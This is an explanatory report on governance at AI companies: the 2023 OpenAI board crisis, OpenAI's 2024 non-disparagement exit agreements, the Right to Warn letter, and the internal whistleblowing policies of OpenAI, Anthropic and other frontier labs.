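On one reading, the staff saved OpenAI from a reckless decision. Sutskever now says the process was "rushed" because the board was inexperienced, and that he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. His memo relied heavily on what Murati had told him. In it, he alleged that Altman had lied about whether a new model needed to go before the board that reviewed releases for safety. Sutskever admitted in his deposition that he knew of this only second-hand and had not spoken to the colleague whose opinion Altman had allegedly misrepresented. Nadella told the court that the directors' handling of the affair was "amateur city". OpenAI points out that in the months after Altman's return it added five independent directors, a stronger policy on conflicts of interest and a whistleblower hotline.

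The other reading is that the staff disabled a safeguard the first time anyone used it. OpenAI had a nonprofit board that could act against the financial interests of everyone else involved, and when the board did so, those interests prevailed. Mollman (2023), in *OpenAI investors' race to reinstate Sam Altman*, described how the AI scientist Gary Marcus was already worried that weekend about investors overpowering the board. Scientific American's *OpenAI's Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity* concluded that the board was now "entirely subordinate to Altman". That is an overstatement, because the board made Altman accept an investigation and wait four months for a seat. But OpenAI did not publish a full report of the investigation, and staff reportedly could not give evidence to it confidentially. The former employee who spoke to Obsolete described the new directors as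 mostly Altman loyalists.

Testimony in the spring 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit made the board's complaint look more serious than it had in 2023. Toner spoke of a "pattern of behavior" (Fortune, 2026). Murati, who had championed Altman's return, described "Sam saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person" (*In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, Khaleej Times, 2026). Altman said there had been misunderstandings and "I was not trying to deceive the board" (*Musk v. Altman live updates*, ABC7 News). The jury found for OpenAI because Musk had sued too late, so it did not settle who was right. Sutskever's evidence needs some care because he still had a financial interest in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his lawyers. Those ties might lead a witness to go easy on Altman, which makes Sutskever's criticism of him more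 believable.

The two readings are compatible. The directors seem to have had a substantial reason for acting, but they explained it so badly that hardly any of the people whose support they needed could judge it. Employees overturned the decision without hearing the evidence, and far fewer might have signed the letter if the directors had shown them even part of the memo on the Friday.

### Whether more power for employees means more safety

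In November 2023 OpenAI's employees had more influence than any group of AI workers before or since, and they used it to restore Sam Altman, the chief executive whom the safety-minded part of the board had tried to remove. This is a reason to doubt the assumption, common among people who want safer AI, that giving employees more influence would help. Nobody has shown that Altman's return made any particular model more dangerous, and the board had complained about his candour without accusing him of releasing something unsafe. But directors who depend on the chief executive for information can't supervise safety if they can't trust what they hear, and any later board that considers dismissing Altman will remember that this attempt failed.

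The affair also supports a broader objection to relying on employees. Nobody elected them, they do not represent the people whom AI may harm, and many own shares that gain value when the company grows quickly. The usual reply, that boards and executives are also unelected and have financial interests, is fair for most companies but weaker for OpenAI in 2023. Its independent directors held no shares and had a formal duty to the public, while its staff could hold shares and had no such duty. But the directors chose their own successors, and a handful of them could make a decision affecting hundreds of employees and millions of users without owing any of them an explanation.

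Former employees have also opposed OpenAI's leadership. In April 2025, twelve of them filed a court brief supporting Musk's lawsuit to stop the company from removing the nonprofit's control. One wrote that the company had used its charter as "a facade to manipulate its workforce and the public", according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI answered that the nonprofit "isn't going anywhere", and in May it announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who could have blocked the plan, probably influenced that decision more than the brief did.

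Employees may refuse, alone or together, to work for people they distrust. But the letter, signed by 747 people, also demanded a change in who governed the company. It is reasonable to hold people who make that demand to the standards they would expect of a board, including hearing the evidence first and being open about what they stand to gain.

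## OpenAI's exit agreements and the Right to Warn letter, 2024

From 2019 until May 2024, people who resigned from OpenAI stood to lose vested equity, often worth millions of dollars, unless they promised never to criticise the company. The journalist Kelsey Piper exposed the practice in Vox, and OpenAI dropped most of it within days. A group of current and former staff then asked every frontier AI company to give employees much more freedom to warn the public.

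### What leavers had to sign

OpenAI sent departing employees a "general release", a contract in which they gave up legal claims against the company and accepted non-disclosure and non-disparagement terms. According to documents that Vox obtained, they had 60 days to sign if they wanted to keep their vested equity, but in two cases the papers expired after seven days. When one person asked for two more weeks, a representative replied that not signing "could impact your equity".

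Employers often pay departing employees extra for their silence, but OpenAI offered them only what they had already earned. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

When one former employee refused to sign and sought legal advice, OpenAI changed its threat and said he could not take part in future tender offers, in which a private company lets people sell their shares. OpenAI's shares were not traded on a stock exchange, so this would have left him with valuable shares he could not sell. OpenAI could have excluded him and still truthfully said that it had never taken anyone's vested equity. Its incorporation documents also gave it "sole and absolute discretion" to cut a dismissed employee's vested equity to zero.

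Someone bound only by a confidentiality agreement can still tell a newspaper that OpenAI's published safety policy is inadequate, but a non-disparagement agreement forbids such criticism even if it is true. According to Piper's first story, as quoted by the blogger Simon Willison, OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement lasted for life, and signatories broke it if they acknowledged that it existed. That secrecy made the agreement more harmful, because outsiders who heard no complaints from former staff did not know that a contract might be the reason.

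Confidentiality agreements may have suppressed more criticism than non-disparagement agreements did. In comments that TheZvi reproduced, Beth Barnes pointed out that a confidentiality agreement already bans any criticism based on what a person saw at work. Barnes, who signed the release on leaving OpenAI and later founded METR, which evaluates AI models, also described informal pressures, such as a lab becoming less keen to collaborate or making life harder for a critic's former colleagues.

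### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher, and his work included forecasting AI progress. In 2023 he told Altman that the company should "pivot to safety". Kokotajlo recalled that Altman claimed to agree but that little changed. He resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as its systems approached human-level intelligence. In a *New York Times* report, he put his vested equity at about $1.7 million, the vast majority of his net worth. TIME later put it at about $2 million.

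Kokotajlo had 60 days to sign the agreement, which would bar him from ever criticising OpenAI. If he refused, he expected to lose all his equity, which was nearly everything he owned. His confidentiality agreements would bind him either way, so refusing would only preserve his right to state opinions and discuss public facts. He and his wife decided that this right was worth more than the equity, and he told OpenAI that he could not sign because he thought the policy was unethical.

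Kokotajlo confirmed in May 2024 that he had kept his equity despite his refusal, according to the Wikipedia article *Daniel Kokotajlo (researcher)*. But he could not have known he would keep it when he refused, and Vox found that most former employees gave in. A policy like this leaves criticism to people who can afford to lose the money or who feel unusually strongly.

### Jan Leike's resignation

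Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling superhuman AI, both left the company in mid-May 2024. On 17 May Leike said publicly that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He had disagreed with the leadership about priorities for some time and had reached "a breaking point". The team had been "struggling for compute", or computing power, although OpenAI had promised it 20% of the company's total, as Transformer reported. Also on 17 May, OpenAI shut the team down and said it would spread the work across its other research groups.

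Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied the next day. They agreed that safety work had to keep up with more capable models, and said it was "ok" if meeting their safety bar delayed releases, according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit*. The passages Axios reported did not address Leike's complaint about computing power. In a later reply to senators, OpenAI denied that it had ever committed the computing power to that particular team. Outsiders could not check either account because they did not know how much computing power the team had asked for or received.

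### OpenAI's reversal

Piper's first story also appeared on 17 May. Altman apologised the next day, saying that OpenAI had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that "the team" had noticed it about a month earlier.

On 22 May Vox published documents that made these accounts harder to believe. Kwon had signed a separation letter that plainly stated the 60-day condition, and Altman had signed the incorporation documents in April 2023. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* took this to suggest that Altman did know. His signature does not prove this, since chief executives sign long documents they have not read. Fortune reported that Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Anthropic, said in an April 2025 court declaration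 that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about the extent of his knowledge.

OpenAI promised to remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and to release former employees from them, except where the company had also promised not to disparage the employee. But only some of its emails said that it was "releasing" the recipient. Others said that it "does not intend to enforce" the agreement, which is weaker because OpenAI could change its mind. Jeremy Schlatter, who had worked there in 2017, noticed that the release did not cover the ban on mentioning the agreement, and had to ask permission to say that OpenAI had released him. Still, Piper was confident that the company had released most people. The half-dozen or so former employees she had spoken to beforehand all later said that it had released them.

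OpenAI was less definite about share sales. In at least two tender offers, it had capped sales at $2 million for former employees and $10 million for current ones, according to CNBC reporting quoted by TheZvi. The company said former employees had always been able to sell at the same price as everyone else and that it did not "expect" this to change.

Press coverage almost certainly forced the reversal. According to Kwon, OpenAI had known about the clause for a month, but it announced a change only the day after Piper's story.

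### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

In June 2024 one or more anonymous whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, about the agreements. An SEC rule forbids impeding anyone from reporting possible securities violations to the agency. The whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's non-disparagement terms made no exception for such reports, that staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and that they had to waive the rewards Congress created for whistleblowers. ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* describes a follow-up letter of 1 July that urged the agency to act quickly. OpenAI had already changed its exit papers by then, but the whistleblowers argued that the SEC should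 still act. In 2015 the SEC had sanctioned the engineering company KBR over a similar agreement even though KBR agreed to fix the wording.

The whistleblowers' lawyer, Stephen Kohn, said the SEC had responded, but The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* could not establish whether the agency had opened an investigation. On 1 August Senator Chuck Grassley (2024) asked Altman for the revised agreements, details of any SEC investigations since 2023, and how many employees had asked to disclose information to federal authorities. No finding or penalty against OpenAI over the agreements is publicly known.

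Even a successful complaint would have done little to help someone worried about a dangerous model. The SEC's rule protects reports of securities law violations, and building a dangerous model does not break securities law unless the company also misleads investors.

### The Right to Warn letter

Thirteen people had already asked for broader protection in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, published on 4 June 2024. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees. Five former employees signed by name: Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler. Four current and two former employees signed anonymously. The other two signatories were Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who still worked there and was the only current employee of any company to sign by name. Nanda had no particular complaint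 about an employer and signed partly to show that the letter was not only about OpenAI. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower law did not help them because it focuses on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. As an example, Kokotajlo told the *New York Times* he had been told that Microsoft tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India in 2022 without approval from a safety board it ran jointly with OpenAI. He said some OpenAI staff believed the test used an unreleased version of GPT-4. Microsoft's spokesman denied this when the story appeared. If Kokotajlo was right, the companies had broken their own procedure, but not necessarily a law.

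Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found the specific allegations thin, but noted that confidentiality agreements might explain why.

The signatories asked companies to commit to four principles:

1. The company will not ban criticism about risk, or punish it by interfering with vested equity or other benefits a person has already earned.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to take concerns about risk to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation.
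3. It will support a culture of open criticism and let staff raise such concerns with those bodies or the public, as long as they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. Until an adequate anonymous process exists, staff may go to the public straight away.

### Objections to the four principles

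When a company buys an employee's silence about risk, the bargain also affects people who might have needed the warning, and they have no say in it. The Right to Warn letter's ban on non-disparagement agreements left companies free to restrict criticism unrelated to risk, so it would restrict them little. An employer might still object that adults should be free to sell their silence. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed in April 2024 shortly before nearly $1 million of equity was due to vest, says that the company offered him the equity if he signed its exit papers. He refused, but the company was at least offering him something he had not yet earned.

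An outside organisation that held confidential, anonymous reports from several AI companies would be an obvious target for spies. Anonymous reports are also harder to check, and some will be wrong. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, Saunders proposed sending each concern at the same time to the whole board, any relevant regulator and a technical expert in a government body without regulatory powers. The independent organisation would have to protect the company's secrets, but could announce that it had received several concerns and thought the company was acting irresponsibly on a particular issue. A company would struggle to answer such a vague accusation. Even so, a mistaken alarm does far less harm in a private channel than in a newspaper, which is a good reason to create a private channel.

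The obvious difficulty with open criticism is that it could reveal trade secrets. Saunders distinguishes these from confidential information in general, which can include anything a company has not published. He defines a trade secret as technical knowledge that another organisation could use to copy the system. An employee could therefore reveal that managers had dismissed a safety concern, but not how the company trained its model. This distinction is useful, but it does not cover every dangerous disclosure. If a tester found a prompt that got a model to help with a biological weapon, the prompt would arguably not be a trade secret, because nobody could use it to copy the model. Publishing it before the company had fixed the fault would still be dangerous, so the principle also needed an exception for security.

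The most disputed demand was protection for people who publish confidential information. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI said it would give safety staff "carte blanche" to disclose secrets on their own judgement. Achiam argued that AI companies had let employees talk freely about catastrophic risk because they could trust them with secrets, and that without that trust product teams would stop inviting safety staff to sensitive meetings. Amanda Askell of Anthropic replied that colleagues trusted Askell to be reasonable, so they included Askell in discussions about launches, knowing this might cause delays. But Askell was describing objections made inside the company, which do not require anyone to publish a secret.

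Relying on individual judgement is risky because a single employee's mistake can make a secret public. In an invented example, 1,000 employees know a secret, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of wrongly concluding that the public must hear it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them publishes it is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63%. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse, in which the person who most overestimates the benefit decides for everyone because anyone can act alone.

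The signatories answered that staff should go public only as a last resort, and that companies would have little reason to build a good internal process unless its failure had consequences. Saunders imagines a company that promises to answer concerns within 30 days. An employee hears nothing, and then tells a reporter as little confidential information as possible. In that example the process has fairly clearly failed. It is harder to judge when a company investigates, answers on time and disagrees, and the letter did not define failure precisely enough to settle such cases. TheZvi thinks the principle goes too far as written, but that companies should at least not sue or blacklist people who speak out. This narrower rule is easier to defend, because a company could still dismiss someone it no longer trusted without ruining them.

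### What the companies had granted by the end of 2026

OpenAI immediately responded that it was proud of its safety record and already had an anonymous integrity hotline. Google declined to comment to the *New York Times*, and its DeepMind lab did not respond to TIME.

By December 2026 OpenAI had largely met the letter's demand about non-disparagement, though there was an exception for mutual agreements and some doubt about share sales. The contract that Sofia Liguori published in October 2026 suggests that Google DeepMind had not met it.

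Companies had partly met the demand for anonymous reporting. OpenAI had its hotline and later published a policy on raising concerns. Askell said in 2024 that Anthropic had an anonymous hotline for reporting breaches of its safety policy. But the signatories wanted a channel that also reached regulators and an independent organisation.

Progress on open criticism is harder to judge. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September 2026 that racing forward at all costs "seems absurd" once one grasps the stakes. A senior scientist's warning about the whole industry doesn't show whether a junior engineer can safely describe a failed test. Nolan (2026) observed in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that AI labs alone still decided what the public learned about their safety incidents.

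OpenAI had not promised not to punish people who publish confidential information as a last resort, and no other frontier AI company is publicly known to have made that promise. On 29 October 2026, twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). They wrote after OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. The company says the three broke its rules on sensitive information, but they deny giving confidential information to anyone outside. Legislators have also responded to the Right to Warn letter with bills that could protect employees whether or not their companies agreed.

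## Internal reporting channels at OpenAI, Anthropic and their rivals

OpenAI answered the Right to Warn letter by pointing to its anonymous hotline, but a hotline does little good unless someone competent and independent handles the reports. No frontier AI company had published its internal reporting rules before October 2024, so outsiders could not judge whether any of them met that standard. OpenAI published its rules that month, a few months after the dispute over its exit agreements, and Anthropic published part of its own in December 2025. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit hosted by a German support group for whistleblowers, is campaigning for the other companies to do the same.

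### A report at OpenAI

OpenAI revised its Raising Concerns Policy on 12 January 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). The policy applies to employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company. It expressly protects former employees and job applicants only in the European Union, where the law requires this.

OpenAI handles reports of misconduct differently from AI safety concerns. Misconduct means breaking the law or a company policy, or creating a health and safety risk in the workplace. An AI safety concern is a good-faith worry that OpenAI's models or products could harm customers, other people or society, whether or not anyone has broken a rule.

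Suppose a tester believes that OpenAI is about to release a model without properly testing its hacking ability, because a manager deliberately skipped a test that company policy requires. The tester can report this as suspected misconduct to a manager, Compliance, human resources, Legal or the security investigators, or through the Integrity Line, which takes anonymous reports. OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days. It checks for conflicts of interest and assigns investigators, who collect documents, interview people and decide whether someone broke a rule. They then agree the outcome and any discipline with "the appropriate manager". The tester should hear something within 30 days unless there are extenuating circumstances. The board's audit committee may also hear about the allegation if it is serious.

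At OpenAI, a tester's belief that the agreed tests were inadequate counts as an AI safety concern. The company prefers staff to discuss such concerns with colleagues first, but they can go to Compliance or the Integrity Line at any time. Compliance then consults experts on the subject. Its stated goal is to find out whether the right people are making, or have made, the decision with enough information. If so, it can leave the decision alone. If not, it can involve senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group (staff who review dangerous capabilities and advise the leadership) or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI does not consider this process a formal investigation and sets no deadline for it.

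The boundary between AI safety concerns and misconduct is awkward. OpenAI counts breaches of its Preparedness Framework, its policy on catastrophic risks, as AI safety concerns, but intentional violations of its AI safety policies as misconduct. A tester who notices a missing test will often not know whether someone left it out on purpose, yet that determines whether anyone formally investigates.

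Compliance can exchange messages with an anonymous reporter through the Integrity Line, and OpenAI says it cannot access metadata that would identify the person. But if a tester reports a concern about a test that only three people ran, the company could still narrow down who sent it.

OpenAI forbids retaliation against anyone who reports in good faith, meaning with a reasonable belief that there is a problem. Managers who retaliate can lose their jobs. The company's definition of retaliation includes dismissing, demoting, isolating or singling out the person who reported. It excludes "honest feedback or performance management", so a resentful manager could try to pass off retaliation as one of these.

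Staff may also report to regulators, law enforcement or Congress without telling OpenAI. The policy refers them to the California attorney general's hotline, including for potentially catastrophic safety problems. It does not give them the same freedom to approach journalists or independent safety organisations, though an appendix explains the limited circumstances in which EU law protects public disclosure. The policy treats unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct. OpenAI said the three researchers it dismissed in October 2026 had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures", according to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*.

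### What changed from the 2024 version

The policy OpenAI (2024) published in October 2024 was three pages long, compared with thirteen now. It listed AI safety as a ground for a report only where someone had violated a law, regulation or company policy. OpenAI referred objections to its business or policy decisions to the teams responsible for the subject, which might well have made the decision the employee was questioning. The policy set no deadlines, and OpenAI gave feedback case by case.

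The revision added the separate route for safety concerns, deadlines for misconduct reports, and a possible check for retaliation 30 to 45 days after some cases close. It also listed Congress among the outside bodies staff may approach.

Not every change favoured the person reporting. The new version drops a sentence from OpenAI's 2024 policy that prohibited staff from trying to identify people who report anonymously, along with a request that staff not investigate for themselves. Collecting evidence is still risky for employees, because the new policy treats taking documents out of the company's systems as theft unless the law protects it.

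### A report at Anthropic

Anthropic's published reporting policy covers only breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages catastrophic risks. Anthropic had separate, unpublished policies for other misconduct, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). Under the December 2025 version of the reporting policy, staff could report anonymously through NAVEX, an outside reporting service. Reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive who oversees the scaling policy, or to Anthropic's president if they concerned that officer.

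Anthropic revised its reporting policy in February 2026, adding more channels and a way for staff to ask informally whether something might be a breach (Anthropic, 2026). This should help staff who are unsure, since asking a question is easier than accusing a colleague.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, as revised in 2026, contains the company's main promises on reporting. Staff must be able to choose who receives their report, and the choices must include at least one executive who does not report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If a report concerns the officer's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, correct any breach it confirms, keep a record and protect the reporter from retaliation. Every quarter it tells the board about all reports, confirmed or not. It must promptly notify the board of any confirmed breach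 that involves a material safety risk, and may also tell the public.

The rule about the officer is needed because the officer both approves decisions about models and receives complaints that those decisions broke the policy. The chief executive shares the final say on risk assessments with the officer, but Anthropic has made no equivalent promise about reports on the chief executive.

Anthropic has also promised to share its full risk reports with at least 200 employees, which lets many people notice if the published version leaves out something important. It has promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from publicly raising safety concerns. In a late 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, Anthropic said it also broadly protected staff who went to regulators or other outsiders.

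| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who may report | Staff, contractors and others who provide services | Staff; the 2025 version apparently also covered research partners |
| Concerns covered | Misconduct, and safety concerns even if nobody broke a rule | Possible breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy |
| Who receives them | Compliance or the Integrity Line; for misconduct also managers, Legal and others | The Responsible Scaling Officer or another executive; a board member if the officer is the subject |
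| Anonymous reports | Yes | Yes |
| What the review decides | For misconduct, whether someone broke a rule; for safety, whether the right people decided with enough information | Whether the company breached its policy |
| Deadlines | For misconduct, two business days to acknowledge and 30 days to update; none for safety | None in the main policy, only a promise to act "promptly" |
| The board's role | May hear about serious cases | Receives quarterly updates on all reports |
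| Going to a regulator | Expressly protected | Protected, according to Anthropic's survey answer |

OpenAI's published policy is more useful to an employee who thinks a decision is dangerous but within the rules. Anthropic's is more useful to an employee who has found a breach, mainly because the board will hear about the report even if managers reject it.

### What Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have disclosed

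The Future of Life Institute found in late 2025 that Google's public code of conduct lists ways to raise concerns and forbids retaliation, but that its detailed reporting policies are internal. Meta's code of conduct mentions a "Whistleblower and Complaint Policy" that the public cannot find. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had said only that its employees were protected if they told government agencies about imminent threats to public safety. None of the three had published a full policy by late January 2026, according to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026).

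The Institute's survey, which gives some idea of what the private policies contain, included 16 mostly multiple-choice questions about whistleblowing. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI answered at least some of them. Fortune (2025) reported that Meta was the only one of the five American companies that did not respond to the survey.

xAI described the weakest policy. It covered only violations of the law and set no deadlines. Google DeepMind said that its own policy also covered safety concerns that broke no rule and pressure to suppress such concerns. It chose the strongest option on deadlines, which promised an acknowledgement within 7 days, an update within 30 and an outcome within 90. Staff could go to the company's leaders and to regulators if it missed them. These are better terms than OpenAI or Anthropic has published, if the answer is accurate. But nobody outside Google can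 check it against the policy.

Some of the companies' answers give reason for caution. All four said their investigators could look into senior management and hire outside experts without anyone's approval. On a question about external disclosures that mentioned journalists and civil-society groups, OpenAI chose the option for the fullest protection, but its explanatory note referred only to government agencies. Google DeepMind said its policy was public, and linked to Google's code of conduct, but the Institute did not accept that as a public whistleblowing policy.

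Google DeepMind acknowledged that its agreements limited what people could say publicly about AI risk. The employment contract that Sofia Liguori published a year later is consistent with this.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) reports an expert panel's grades for nine companies on "governance and accountability". The highest grade was a B, and four companies received an F. Each grade combines four indicators, so it is at most a rough guide to how a company treats someone who reports a concern.

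### The campaign for publication

AIWI launched its campaign in July 2025 with more than 35 signatories, including former employees of AI companies. It rates companies only on transparency, according to its *AI Companies*. At Level 0, a company discloses little more than that a policy exists. At Level 1, it publishes the policy in enough detail for outsiders to assess it. Level 2 requires evidence of how the system works in practice, such as how many reports the company received, what it did about them, and how many of the people who reported later left. No frontier AI company was at Level 2 when AIWI published its ratings.

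AIWI acknowledges that a company with a bad policy can score well on this scale. It argues that companies should still publish their policies, because they contain no trade secrets and because staff and outside experts can only find faults in a policy they can read. Publishing statistics on whistleblowing cases is not unusual either. A 2024 study cited by AIWI found that 54% of 70 Dutch companies did so.

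AIWI also cites a 2020 George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 American public companies. Companies with more reports faced fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. Companies that encourage reports may simply be better run, so the study does not show that the reports prevented the fines, but it does suggest that an unused hotline is not a sign that a company is doing well.

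AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, told Transformer (*Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*) that one AI company had sent a cease-and-desist letter in response to the campaign, but he would not name the company.

AIWI appeared to have more success with OpenAI. It compared the 2024 policy with EU law and with best-practice principles from the anti-corruption organisation Transparency International, had specialists review the analysis, and sent OpenAI 13 recommendations. By AIWI's preliminary count, the January 2026 revision at least partly addressed eight of them. OpenAI said it had already been rewriting the policy when the recommendations arrived, and a new California law had given it another reason to do so.

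AIWI called the resulting policy the most comprehensive at any frontier AI company, but found that it lacked a right of appeal, a clear statement that the promises against retaliation were legally binding, and a commitment to measure whether the system worked. AIWI also counted the deadlines as fixing a critical problem, which was probably too generous because they apply only to misconduct reports. Its analysis of the document cannot show whether managers follow the policy.

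### Ratings of speak-up culture

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assesses how 12 companies say they manage catastrophic risks. The researchers, from the nonprofit SaferAI, scored each company's published framework from 0 to 100% on 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One researcher made the first assessment on the governance criteria, and two others checked all the scores for consistency.

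Twelve companies were scored on risk culture, a category that includes speak-up culture (how far a company encourages staff to voice concerns), the example that leaders set, and how aware staff are of risk. Eight of them scored 10% or less. The chipmaker NVIDIA scored highest, with 75%, for building attention to risk into everyday work. Anthropic and xAI each scored 50%.

xAI's score is surprising for a company whose whistleblowing policy, by its own account, covers only violations of the law. But the researchers assessed only what companies wrote in their safety frameworks. A separate document, such as OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy, could help a company's score only as far as its framework referred to it. The scores therefore say very little about whether an engineer at any of these companies would dare to object. To find that out, someone would have to ask the engineers.

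### Why insiders distrust the channels

AIWI has asked some AI company insiders about internal reporting in interviews and an anonymous survey. Many did not know about their company's reporting system or did not understand it. One respondent said of the procedures that "it feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly". Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". At least one former insider said their company automatically told managers when someone attended training on whistleblowing. AIWI does not say how many people took part, so it is unclear how common these views are.

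A larger survey could help. In 2026 AIWI asked staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta what stops them from speaking up and how their companies assess concerns. Coventry University's ethics board approved the survey. AIWI has promised a report but does not appear to have published any results as of early December 2026.

People with a grievance may be more likely to respond to AIWI's survey, so the results will need careful reading. AIWI also has to confirm that anonymous respondents work at these companies. It tries to do this by asking about details only insiders would know and by looking for suspicious patterns in how people complete the survey. It does not plan to compare the companies, so job applicants probably won't be able to use the report to find out where it is safest to complain.

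Data on whistleblowers in other industries offer some support for the insiders' fears. According to AIWI, people who first reported internally account for 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the SEC. But most whistleblowers start internally, including about 75% of those who received SEC awards, so this group would account for most retaliation cases even if internal reporting were no riskier than going outside the company.

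If the 75% figure held for all whistleblowers, 750 of every 1,000 would have reported internally first and 250 would not. If 100 of the 1,000 suffered retaliation, 95 of them would be among the 750 (about 13%) and 5 among the 250 (2%). Those who reported internally first would then be about six times as likely to suffer retaliation. The true ratio could be quite different, since people who win awards are not typical whistleblowers. Part of the gap also arises because employers can't punish whistleblowers they don't know about.

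### Lawyers as investigators

Until the 2026 revision, OpenAI's Legal team was heavily involved in handling reports. Transformer pointed out that the same team would have to respond on the company's behalf if a report led to a dispute. In advice quoted by AIWI, the National Whistleblower Center warns that company lawyers must act in the company's interest and have no duty to pass complaints to the government. This matters a great deal when a report suggests that the company misled a regulator, because the lawyers may soon be defending the company against the person who made it, though it may not matter when the report helps the company fix a fault cheaply. The company might also claim legal privilege over its lawyers' discussions of the report to keep them out of court, which would make retaliation harder to prove.

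OpenAI has improved matters by putting Compliance in charge, but it has not explained how independent Compliance is of Legal and the executives. Most OpenAI staff are employed at will, so the company can generally dismiss them without giving a reason. AIWI notes that courts usually can't enforce promises in an internal policy unless the company has explicitly made them enforceable.

### Concerns that break no rule

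An Anthropic employee might think that a risk report followed every required step and still reached the wrong conclusion. The published channel does not cover that concern, because it is not a breach of the Responsible Scaling Policy. The vaguer a company's safety policy, the more often this will happen. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the frameworks they assessed used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions, which makes a breach hard to prove. Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute that its whistleblowing policy also covered credible safety concerns that involved no breach of a specific policy, but it had not published that part.

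OpenAI accepts such concerns, but Compliance mainly checks who made the decision and what they knew. This could catch a serious failure, such as a test result that never reached the people approving a release, but it would not help if those people saw the result and misjudged it. OpenAI reasonably asks staff to remember that "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong", since a company with thousands of employees can't reopen every decision that one of them dislikes. But well-informed people can still be wrong about a technical question, and OpenAI's process does not require anyone to answer the employee's technical argument.

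### Reporters who never learn the outcome

OpenAI tells people when it has finished reviewing a safety concern, but it promises to share the outcome only "to the extent appropriate". Anthropic's main policy requires the company to record its findings and inform the board, but does not require it to tell the person who made the report.

Companies have good reasons to keep some outcomes private, especially when they have disciplined someone. Those reasons are weaker when the concern was about whether a test was adequate. An employee who hears nothing back cannot tell whether the company fixed the problem, rejected the concern or forgot about it, and so cannot sensibly decide whether to go to a regulator. Colleagues learn nothing either, which makes them less likely to use the channel.

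The figures that AIWI wants companies to publish would partly solve this. The number of reports would be hard to interpret on its own, because a low number could mean that little went wrong or that nobody trusted the system. Figures on retaliation and on whether the people who raised concerns were satisfied would be more informative, though a company with few reports might have to combine several years of data to avoid identifying people.

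### The nuclear regulator's procedure for technical dissent

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a procedure for disagreements between experts, called a differing professional opinion, that lets staff challenge the agency's position on, for example, a possible safety failure at a power plant. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recommends the procedure as a model for a hypothetical AI project run by the US government.

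The procedure works roughly as follows:

1. An employee submits the disagreement in writing. An employee who wants to stay anonymous can have a surrogate, another person who represents them throughout.
2. The agency appoints a panel of three people, ideally with expertise in the subject and from outside the employee's chain of command. The employee can choose one of them.
3. The panel reviews the evidence and reports to a senior manager, who makes the decision.
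4. An employee who thinks the decision has not dealt with the concern can appeal to a more senior official.

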